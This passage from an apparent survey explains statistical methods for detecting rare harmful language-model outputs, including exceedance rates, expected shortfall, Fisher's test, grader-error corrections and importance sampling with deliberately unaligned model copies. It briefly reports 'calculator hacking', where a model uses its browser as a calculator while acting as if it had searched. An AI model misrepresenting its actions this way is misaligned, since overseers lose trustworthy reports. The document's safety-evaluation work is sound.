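Sometimes the outputs fall into thousands of categories, such as words or kinds of action, and nobody knows in advance which ones will differ. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapt higher criticism to this case, with no need for a known distribution:

1. Count how often each category appears in each sample.
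2. For each category, calculate how surprising the split would be if every occurrence were equally likely to come from either sample.
3. Apply higher criticism to the resulting p-values.

If a model uses a word 12 times and people use it twice, the p-value is 0.013. One such word is weak evidence when thousands are tested, but finding more such words than chance would produce would be evidence of a difference.

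When both distributions have to be estimated and the counts are large, a difference must be twice as strong, on the paper's scale, to be detected as it would if one distribution were known. In theory, with 10,000 categories, higher criticism has an advantage over using the smallest p-value when between about 10 and 100 categories differ. With fewer than 10, the smallest p-value works just as well. Small counts are also a problem for safety work, because an action that a model took five times and people never took still has a p-value of 0.06.

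Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, tried the method on the Federalist Papers, a set of essays about the US constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison wrote most of them, and 12 are disputed between the two. Scores based on the 1,500 most common words separated nearly all of the essays of known authorship by author. The method also lists the words behind each result. An author tended to use these words at a steady rate whatever the topic, so they reflected style more than subject matter.

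Kipnis treats the score as a measure of similarity and doesn't rely on its p-value, because words in real text aren't independent. An evaluator comparing human and machine text would need to do the same. The method would also list any words that a model overuses, most of which are unrelated to harm. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) applies similar reasoning to an article in which only a few sentences have a different author, and argues that methods that don't exploit this rarity are generally ineffective.

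### Tests that show where two samples differ

A significant result is more useful if the evaluator can see which grades differ. Goldman and Kaplan's procedure draws a band around each of the two empirical distribution functions and declares a difference at every grade where the bands don't overlap. The bands are narrower in the tails and are based on exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Simulation sets their width so that the chance of any false declaration is at most 5%.

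This makes the test about equally sensitive across the whole distribution. In the simpler case of one sample and a known distribution, an overall false-positive rate of 10% leaves each position a rate of about 1% if there are 20 responses, and 0.5% if there are 100. An evaluator who cares only about high grades could ignore the lower half of the scale to regain some sensitivity. Goldman and Kaplan warn that researchers may be tempted to try different patterns of sensitivity to find the one that gives the most rejections, so the evaluator should choose the pattern before seeing the data.

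The guarantee covers statements such as "the model exceeds grade 60 more often than people do", but not statements about quantiles, such as "the model's 99% quantile is higher". Goldman and Kaplan construct an example with samples of 6 and 12 in which the chance of a false statement about the median is 14.6%, although the nominal rate is 5%.

Global envelope tests produce a similar picture by shuffling responses between the samples. Konstantinou and colleagues compute the curve of differences between the two distribution functions, then recompute it for thousands of random relabellings of the pooled responses. They draw a band around the least extreme 95% of the curves. The test rejects if the real curve leaves the band, and the grades where it leaves show where the samples differ. Unlike the KS band, this band changes width along the scale.

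One experiment compared a normal distribution with t distributions, which have heavier tails, using up to 200 observations per sample. KS had extremely low power, and all the envelope tests did better. The most powerful version compared the quantiles of the two samples, and the least powerful compared smoothed densities. The order was reversed when one distribution had two separate peaks. In the tail experiment with 1,000 observations per sample, the curve left the band at values only about one standard deviation from the centre, which are fairly common, so the results are weak evidence about events as rare as one in a thousand.

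### Exceedance probabilities and extreme quantiles

The simplest measure of the tail itself is the exceedance probability, estimated as the share of responses graded above a threshold. An evaluator can compare two shares directly if the threshold was fixed beforehand. The measure shows how often the model exceeds the threshold but not by how much, so grades of 61 and 100 count the same if both are above it.

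To calculate a quantile, we choose a share of responses and find the corresponding grade. The 99% quantile, which people in finance call the 99% value at risk, is the lowest grade with at least 99% of responses at or below it. In the example, it is 49.5 for people and 50 for the model. These are almost identical because the harmful responses begin just past the 99% mark. At 99.5%, the quantiles are 49.75 and 90. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a quantile often understates tail risk because it doesn't account for anything more extreme.

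Extreme quantiles also depend on very few responses. A new sample of 1,000 from the same model would have a 42% chance of containing 11 or more harmful responses, which would raise the estimated 99% quantile from about 50 to 90. The worst of 1,000 responses isn't a safe upper limit for the 99.9% quantile, because it has a 37% chance of falling below the true value. An evaluator would need 2,995 responses to be 95% sure that the worst one is at or above that quantile.

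Researchers can test a difference between quantiles with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed responses and recalculates the difference each time. The bootstrap works badly when only a few responses lie beyond the quantile, because resampling can't add new values to the tail.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average grade of the worst fraction q of responses. An evaluator estimates it from n responses by averaging the nq highest grades. At 1%, it is 49.75 for people and 90 for the model, so it shows the difference that the 99% quantile does not show.

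Chen and colleagues give a simple standard error for large samples:

SE = SD(max{xᵢ, Q}) / (q√n)

Here Q is the estimated quantile at 1 − q, and the formula replaces every grade below Q with Q before taking the standard deviation. The standard error is 12.6 points for the model and less than 0.1 for people. The difference of 40.25 points is therefore 3.2 standard errors, the same as for the largest ratio, because almost all of the uncertainty in both comes from how many harmful responses the sample happens to contain. Expected shortfall adds information about severity, but it doesn't make the ten responses stronger evidence of a difference.

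The formula is unreliable with so few responses in the tail. A 95% interval for the model would run from 65 to 115, even though the scale stops at 100. The estimate also tends to be too low. Over many samples, it would average about 85, below the true value of 90. For example, if a sample has only six harmful responses, its worst ten include four ordinary ones, and the estimate is 74.

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), Shi, Xi and colleagues used 200 data points to set limits on the expected shortfall of image and text classifiers, where the loss was the share of correct labels that the classifier missed. Limits based on the normal approximation held in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, below the promised confidence level. Limits based on Berk–Jones bands always held but were very loose, though in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), which averaged the worst 10% of losses,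 they had given the tightest guarantees of the methods compared.

Shi and colleagues' new method uses the gaps between the 200 observed losses. If future losses come from the same distribution, every way of dividing them among those gaps is equally likely. The method assigns each future loss the highest value in its gap and calculates the risk for many random divisions. The resulting limits were much tighter and held between 90% and 96% of the time. The top gap runs from the worst observed loss to the maximum possible one, so the method allows for losses worse than any in the data.

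Researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) can limit risks including extreme quantiles and expected shortfall. Chen and colleagues use human toxicity ratings to decide which of a model's responses to allow. An automatic scorer rates every response, and the method picks the highest cut-off on that score for which the expected shortfall of the human ratings stays below a chosen limit. Because the human data are ratings of the model's responses, the method controls harm as people see it but doesn't compare the model with human conduct.

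*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them among the 11, graded each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The main measure was expected shortfall, the average score of each model's worst 5% of responses (about 45). It ranged from 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.4 for Llama 3.1 405B.

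Abhishek and colleagues argue that average scores hide large differences in the tail, but their own overall results are weak evidence for this. Ranking the models by mean gives the same order as ranking them by expected shortfall, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. Gemini had a slightly higher mean (0.46 and 0.45) but a lower expected shortfall (3.5 and 3.8). They also found that the bootstrap couldn't separate some models with similar scores, and they recommend grouping models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

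*SHARP* gives more convincing evidence of how much the scale matters. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had an expected shortfall of 0.984 and Llama 3.1 405B had 0.998, which look nearly the same. On a logarithmic scale, the figures were 4.5 and 8.4.

A change of scale can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose half of one model's worst 1% of responses are graded 60 and half are graded 90, while another model's are all graded 70. The first model looks worse because its average is higher, at 75. If the panel had graded the second model's responses 80 instead, the second would look worse, although the order of the grades would be the same. Exceedance probabilities and rank tests don't have this problem.

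### Ranking models by risk

The choice of fraction also matters. The narrower model from earlier has 99% of its grades spread evenly from 15 to 35 and 1% at 90. At 5%, the expected shortfall is 48.75 for people and 45.7 for the model, so the model looks safer. At 1%, it is 49.75 for people and 90 for the model.

Stochastic dominance avoids picking a single threshold or fraction. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use two versions of it, which for severity grades work as follows:

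- One model dominates another at first order if it is no more likely to exceed any threshold.
- It dominates at second order if its expected shortfall is no higher at any fraction, from the very worst responses up to the whole sample.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. In the original running example, people dominate the model at both orders. In the narrower example, neither dominates the other, because the ranking depends on which part of the tail the evaluator looks at.

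Real models' curves often cross in this way, and a finite sample can't easily establish that one model is better everywhere. Nitsure and colleagues therefore calculate what share of the squared difference between two models' curves goes against the claimed dominance. The share is 0 if the claim holds completely and 1 if the reverse does. They compare every pair of models, use a large-sample approximation to test the differences, and combine the results into a ranking. On about 5,000 examples scored with eight automatic measures, Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked close to last. It ranked sixth under the usual method, which counts how often a model beats the others but doesn't measure how badly it fails.

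This relaxed version brings back some of the old problem, because it adds up differences over the whole distribution. For the narrower model, 61% of the squared difference between the quantile curves counts against the model. But about 70% of that share comes from the mild end, where its best responses are graded 15 and people's are graded close to 0. An evaluator who saw only the 61% might think it came mostly from the dangerous responses.

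All of these methods need at least some harmful responses in the sample. If a model gives one harmful response in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Giving the upper tail extra weight would then make no difference, because the sample would have no excess there. The evaluator would have to collect more responses or use a method that extrapolates beyond the sample.

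## How many observations does a direct comparison of rare rates need?

The simplest way to compare rare events is to define a harmful event, such as a response with a grade of 60 or more, and compare how often it occurs in each sample. This ignores the rest of the distribution. In the running example, the event occurs 10 times for the model and 0 times for people, which is strong evidence that the model is worse.

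The evaluator has to define the event before reading the responses, because anyone who reads them first can pick the threshold or kind of harm that best separates the samples. The evaluator can check several kinds of harm if they plan to in advance and lower the significance cut-off to account for the number of tests. With 20 kinds, the cut-off for each is 0.05 divided by 20, or 0.0025.

### Fisher's exact test

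Fisher's exact test takes the total number of events as given and calculates how they would split between the samples by chance. If the labels "human" and "model" meant nothing, each of the ten harmful responses would be about equally likely to fall in either sample. All ten would land in the model's sample about as often as ten coin tosses all come up heads, which is 1 time in 1,024. The exact one-sided p-value, for x model events out of T events in total, is

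p = Σ C(m, i) × C(n, T − i)/C(n + m, T), for every i from x to T

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the running example, p is 0.00095, which is low enough even for an evaluator who checks 20 kinds of harm.

If the two samples are the same size and the human sample contains no events, four events in the model sample give a p-value of about 0.06, and five give about 0.03. A significant result therefore requires at least five events in the model sample, however large the samples are.

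The two samples don't have to be the same size. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave unsafe responses to 35 of the 375 prompts in the other languages and to none of the 75 in English, a difference with a one-sided p-value of 0.0013.

A difference between small counts can look alarming and still be due to chance. *PresenceBench* (2026) found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when models followed a policy for adapting to the user's state, and 1 in 72 without it. With only seven failures in total, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116, which is weak evidence of a difference. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no harm from the policy or a large increase in failures.

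### Rate ratios and zero counts

Sometimes the natural unit is an amount of exposure, such as hours of work or miles driven, instead of a number of responses. Counts of rare, independent events then roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. If the model has x events in exposure m and people have y in exposure n, the rate ratio is

RR = (x/m)/(y/n)

If the true rates are equal, each event has probability m/(m + n) of being one of the model's, so the test again treats events as coin tosses, with a coin that is biased if m and n differ. If a model causes 20 incidents and people cause 10, each in 10,000 hours, the ratio is 2, but its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

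In the running example, the model's rate divided by the human rate is infinite because the human count is zero. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that researchers who get a zero count often conclude that their sample was too small, and argues that this conclusion is unreasonable when the other group has a fair number of events. The data still give a lower limit on the ratio, and with 95% confidence the model's rate is at least 2.9 times the human rate.

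The standard exact interval for a single rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count as high or higher would have the same chance. For 10 events in 1,000 responses, the interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%.

When there are no events, the upper limit has a simple form. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

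p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Finding no harmful responses among the 1,000 human ones shows, with 95% confidence, only that the human rate is below about 0.3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety work, says that regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

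*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers trained by trial and error, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, but 77 if one does. The paper suggests adding trials only while certification still looks possible. This saves effort but can raise the chance of certifying a controller that doesn't meet the limit. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing after 45 trials, and about a 14.5% chance if the evaluator also lets it pass after 77 trials with one failure.

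### From rates to sample sizes

Suppose people never produce the harmful event and the model produces it at rate ε. A one-sided Fisher test requires at least five model events to reach significance, and a Poisson count with an average of 6.7 reaches five 80% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs about 6.7/ε responses on each side for 80% power. For ε = 0.01, that is 670 responses per side. The 1,000 responses in the running example give about 97% power.

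If people sometimes produce the event too, the usual approximation is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)²

where p is the human rate and q is the model's. The 1.645 sets a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%.

| Human rate | Model rate | Responses needed on each side | Expected model events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 670 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 6,700 | 6.7 |
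| 0 | 0.01% | 67,000 | 6.7 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 3,700 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 185,000 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.3 million | 1,400 |

When people never produce the event, these samples are far smaller than the ones the KS test needs. But detecting a model that doubles a human rate of one in 1,000 still takes 18,500 responses each from the model and from people. Fisher's test is slightly conservative and would need about 20,500. A 10% increase over the human rate is practically undetectable with any human sample an evaluator could collect and grade.

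As with KS, extra model responses help only up to a point. Even if the evaluator knew the model's rate ε exactly, they would need about 3/ε human responses, by the rule of three, before a human count of zero would be surprising at that rate. That is 300 responses for a rate of 1% and 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

### Showing that a model is not much worse

All of these sample sizes are for detecting harm. A developer usually wants to show the opposite, that the model is no worse than people, and a non-significant Fisher test can't show that. Non-inferiority testing, which medical researchers use to compare a new treatment with an established one, is a one-sided relative of equivalence testing. For harm rates, the hypotheses are

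- null: model rate − human rate ≥ Δ
- alternative: model rate − human rate < Δ

The margin Δ is the largest excess the evaluator will accept. The model passes if the upper confidence limit for the difference is below Δ.

The European Medicines Agency recommends fixing the margin in advance and using a two-sided 95% interval, equivalent to a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes a looser version with a 90% interval. If people and the model both cause harm at a rate of 0.1% and the margin Δ is 0.1 percentage points, 80% power requires about 15,700 responses from each with the 95% interval and 12,400 with the 90% interval.

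If the event appears in neither a sample of 1,000 model outputs nor a sample of 1,000 human ones, the model's rate could still be as high as 0.3% and the human rate could be zero. The result is therefore enough for a margin of 0.3 percentage points but not for 0.1.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, finds no rule of thumb that works everywhere and asks researchers to explain their choice. With rare harms, a margin that looks small in percentage points can allow a large relative increase. If the human rate is 0.1%, a margin of half a percentage point would let through a model that does harm nearly six times as often.

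Axelsson also warns that standards can slip over a series of trials. If treatment B is not much worse than A, and C is not much worse than B, C may still be much worse than A. The same could happen to a developer who compares each new model only with the previous one. Comparing every model with the same human data would prevent this.

Non-inferiority trials also weaken the incentive to work carefully. Careless work tends to hide differences, and in these trials, unlike ordinary ones, the researcher hopes to find no important difference. Easy prompts, or a grader that overlooks subtle harm, would make a model more likely to pass.

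### An audit of eight safety suites

Few published safety tests are large enough for comparisons like these. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Four of the suites appear below, with the 95% upper limit on the harm rate if a run produces no harmful outputs.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the halving | Upper limit after a clean run |
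|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which requires 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The calculations use the same assumed harm rates for every suite, so only the number of prompts differs. XSTest measures whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the table shows the statistical power of samples of these sizes, not the quality of the suites.

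The last two columns show why Kaur separates comparing two rates from bounding one. A comparison on AdvBench's 520 prompts would miss a halving of the harm rate more than three times out of four. But if a model's true harm rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful output in 520 prompts would be only 0.5%, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, that chance would be 59.4%, and the evaluator would need 2,995 prompts to bring it below 5%.

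Putting 0.5% and 1% into the sample-size formula does give 3,679, and the power of 14.9% is correct for Kaur's z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. But about 13 of those 14.9 percentage points come from cases in which one model gives three or more harmful outputs and the other gives none. Fisher's test wouldn't reject equality for three against zero (p = 0.125), and its power with 250 prompts would be only about 4%. The z-test's false-positive rate does stay close to 5% at these rates, so the difference in power is mostly because Fisher's test is conservative with tiny counts. Boschloo's test, a refinement of Fisher's, has more power and keeps the exact guarantee on false positives.

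Kaur concludes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts outweighs a single reproduced failure, but this doesn't mean that a clean run can cancel out a failure. The calculation compares rates of 1% and 0.5%, which would produce about five and three failures on average. Seeing just one failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it.

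The problem with the prompts that Kaur warns about is harder to fix with a larger sample. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Unless there is some reason to think the test prompts represent real use, a test with no harmful outputs doesn't establish an upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

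To get realistic prompts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reused real ones in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used a grader model to count the replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

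The forecasts were fairly accurate. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts, did so 7 times.

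For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well as the simulation. It was more accurate in 9 of 20 categories, and the study found no significant evidence that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot. Those categories matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

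The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which more data wouldn't fix.

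The study also shows how rare a behaviour can be before a sample of about 700,000 real replies is too small to catch it reliably. The researchers were looking for new kinds of misbehaviour and assumed that their automated audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A Poisson count with an average of 20 falls below ten about 0.5% of the time, so each kind would need to occur at a rate of at least 20 in 700,000, which is 0.00286% or one reply in 35,000. The audit would be more likely to miss anything rarer.

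For known behaviours, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's researchers suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

### When the grader makes mistakes

At rates of a few per 100,000, the measured rate depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, several times the rate that OpenAI predicted for calculator hacking.

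Errors on this scale can hide the difference in the running example too. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 2% of harmless ones. It would wrongly flag about 20 of the 1,000 human responses, none of which are harmful. It would flag about 29 of the model's responses, of which 9 are harmful. Fisher's test on the flagged counts gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, compared with 0.001 for the true counts.

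The general formula for the measured rate is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where r is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the evaluator needs about 3,800 responses on each side to detect an excess rate of 1%, up from 670. For an excess of 0.1%, the number rises from 6,700 to about 320,000. False alarms don't become rarer as the harm does, so the required sample again grows with 1/ε², and the evaluator loses the main advantage of counting events directly.

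*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest limits false alarms when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false, while missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to keep false alarms as low as possible while still catching enough real violations.

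Automatic checks can make simple mistakes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, used a check that looked for typical refusals and counted 6 harmful answers to 218 prompts. A manual audit found only 1 harmful answer, and most of the others were refusals in words that the check didn't recognize.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the formula:

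true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as graders. In the running example it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or exactly 1%. But the evaluator has to estimate f, and a small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the grader flags 20 of 1,000 responses that people have confirmed as harmless. The 95% interval for f runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to include this uncertainty in the final confidence interval.

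The grader may also wrongly flag human and model responses at different rates. If it flags 2% of harmless human responses and 3% of harmless model responses, the measured rates of harm will differ by one percentage point even when all the responses are harmless.

Often the best remedy is to have people read every response the grader flags. The example has only 49 flagged responses, and reading them would leave 9 real harms in one group and none in the other, for a p-value of about 0.002.

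Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal harm that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that graders of customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns people had found. If a grader catches 20% of harmful responses and finds none in n responses, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 15/n instead of 3/n, or 1.5% for 1,000 responses. If nobody has measured how much the grader catches, finding no harm gives no upper bound.

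### Many responses to one prompt

The sample sizes so far also assume independent responses, but safety evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt. Suppose the 1,000 model responses in the running example are 20 responses to each of 50 prompts, and all ten harmful ones came from the same prompt. The model then failed on one of the 50 prompts, and people failed on none. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.5 when it counts prompts instead of responses.

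Usually the responses to a prompt are only partly alike. The standard correction divides the number of responses by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of responses per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, had k = 20 and ρ = 0.258. This gives a design effect of 5.9, so its 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

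Repeating the same prompts soon stops adding much information. At that correlation, 50 prompts can never provide more information than about 194 independent responses (50/0.258), however often the model answers them. The loss can be much larger, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which estimates that counting every response separately in one of its measurements would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold. Repeatedly asking a grader the same question also adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

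*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for average scores that accounts for clusters of related questions. Exact intervals for rare events need a different method, because an effective sample size of 407 isn't a real count of trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from prompt to prompt.

Published reports don't always give enough detail for any of this. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

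Repeated sampling is still useful for learning how a model behaves on particular prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts between 20 and 100 times each, and found failures that one to three responses per prompt could easily miss. Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial, which is reasonable for the failure rate on one fixed prompt but would give far too much confidence about prompts outside the set.

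If people and the model answer the same prompts, the evaluator can shuffle the "human" and "model" labels within each prompt, as *Who Gets Named* does to compare models. Each prompt's difficulty then affects both sides equally. Suppose people also gave 20 answers to each of the 50 prompts, none of them harmful. Shuffling within the one bad prompt gives a p-value of about 0.0002, very strong evidence that the model is worse than people on that prompt. The p-value for whether the model would fail more often than people on new prompts is still 0.5.

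## How can probabilities too small to count be estimated?

Direct counting fails when harmful responses are too rare to appear in any sample an evaluator can collect. To estimate a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, the evaluator needs about 100/p responses, which is 100 million if p is one in a million and 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

Engineers, physicists and financial analysts have long had the same problem, and researchers have recently adapted three of their methods to language models. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Subset simulation reaches a very severe event through a series of milder ones. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the highest risk scores in a sample.

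### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator generates responses from an altered copy of the model that produces the harmful event often. The steps for one prompt are:

1. Generate N responses from the altered copy.
2. Grade each response x, with h(x) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not.
3. For each harmful response, work out p(x), the probability that the original model would give exactly that response, and q(x), the same probability for the altered copy.
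4. Average the ratios:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the response's weight. It is easy to compute for a language model, because multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token gives the probability of the whole response.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to some prompt once in 10,000 times. It gives dangerous instructions outright with probability 0.00006 and hides them in a story with probability 0.00004. The altered copy does so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so every harmful response has a weight of 0.0002. Out of 500 responses from the copy, about 250 are harmful, which gives the correct estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Direct counting would need five million responses to be as precise.

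Real altered copies fall far short of this ideal, but they still help. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often five small open models comply with 313 harmful requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Their estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

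The direct counts were revealing in themselves. This table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful response, first when each model answered once with its most likely tokens and then when it answered 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling:

| Model | One response | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
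| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from errors by the automatic grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" response even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

The accuracy of the estimates is also hard to check for the rarest events. If an event has a probability of one in 10,000, a direct count of 10,000 responses will find it only once on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too small for any of their direct counts to confirm.

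### When the altered copy misses something

The method works badly if the altered copy produces some kinds of harm much more readily than others. In the example, suppose the altered copy gives the instructions outright in 50% of its responses but hides them in a story only once in 100,000. A run of 500 responses then has a 99.5% chance of containing no story, in which case the estimate is about 0.00006 and misses 40% of the risk. In the other 0.5% of runs, a story appears with a weight of 0.00004/0.00001 = 4, and the estimate jumps to about 0.008, 80 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but an evaluator usually has only one run.

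Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here μ is the true probability, and r is the share of the altered copy's responses that are harmful. χ² is the chi-squared distance between the original model's harmful responses and the altered copy's, which is zero when both models produce each kind of harm in the same proportion. The bracket equals 1 for the good altered copy, about 10,000 for direct counting, and about 16,000 for the bad altered copy, so using the bad copy is worse than counting directly.

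The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², doesn't reveal this problem. It is low when a few large weights dominate. In a typical run with the bad copy, all 250 or so harmful responses have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 250, the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high while whole kinds of harmful response are missing from the sample.

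Long responses make the weights unstable because the ratios multiply from token to token. If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the altered copy's at every token, the weight after 100 tokens is about 130. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered copy's. If the original model's share of the mixture is α, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. They can also switch to the original model partway through a response, after which every ratio is 1.

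Grader errors also distort the estimate more. The altered copy in the example gives a harmless response half the time and the original nearly always does, so a harmless response has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true rate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows that samples generated for one definition of harm can give a poor estimate for a broader one. An altered copy of a small story-writing model generated samples for a strict threshold on a toxicity score, and the estimate at that threshold was only 3% off. Reusing those samples for a looser threshold gave an estimate 58% too low, because the altered copy had seldom produced the milder toxic stories that now counted.

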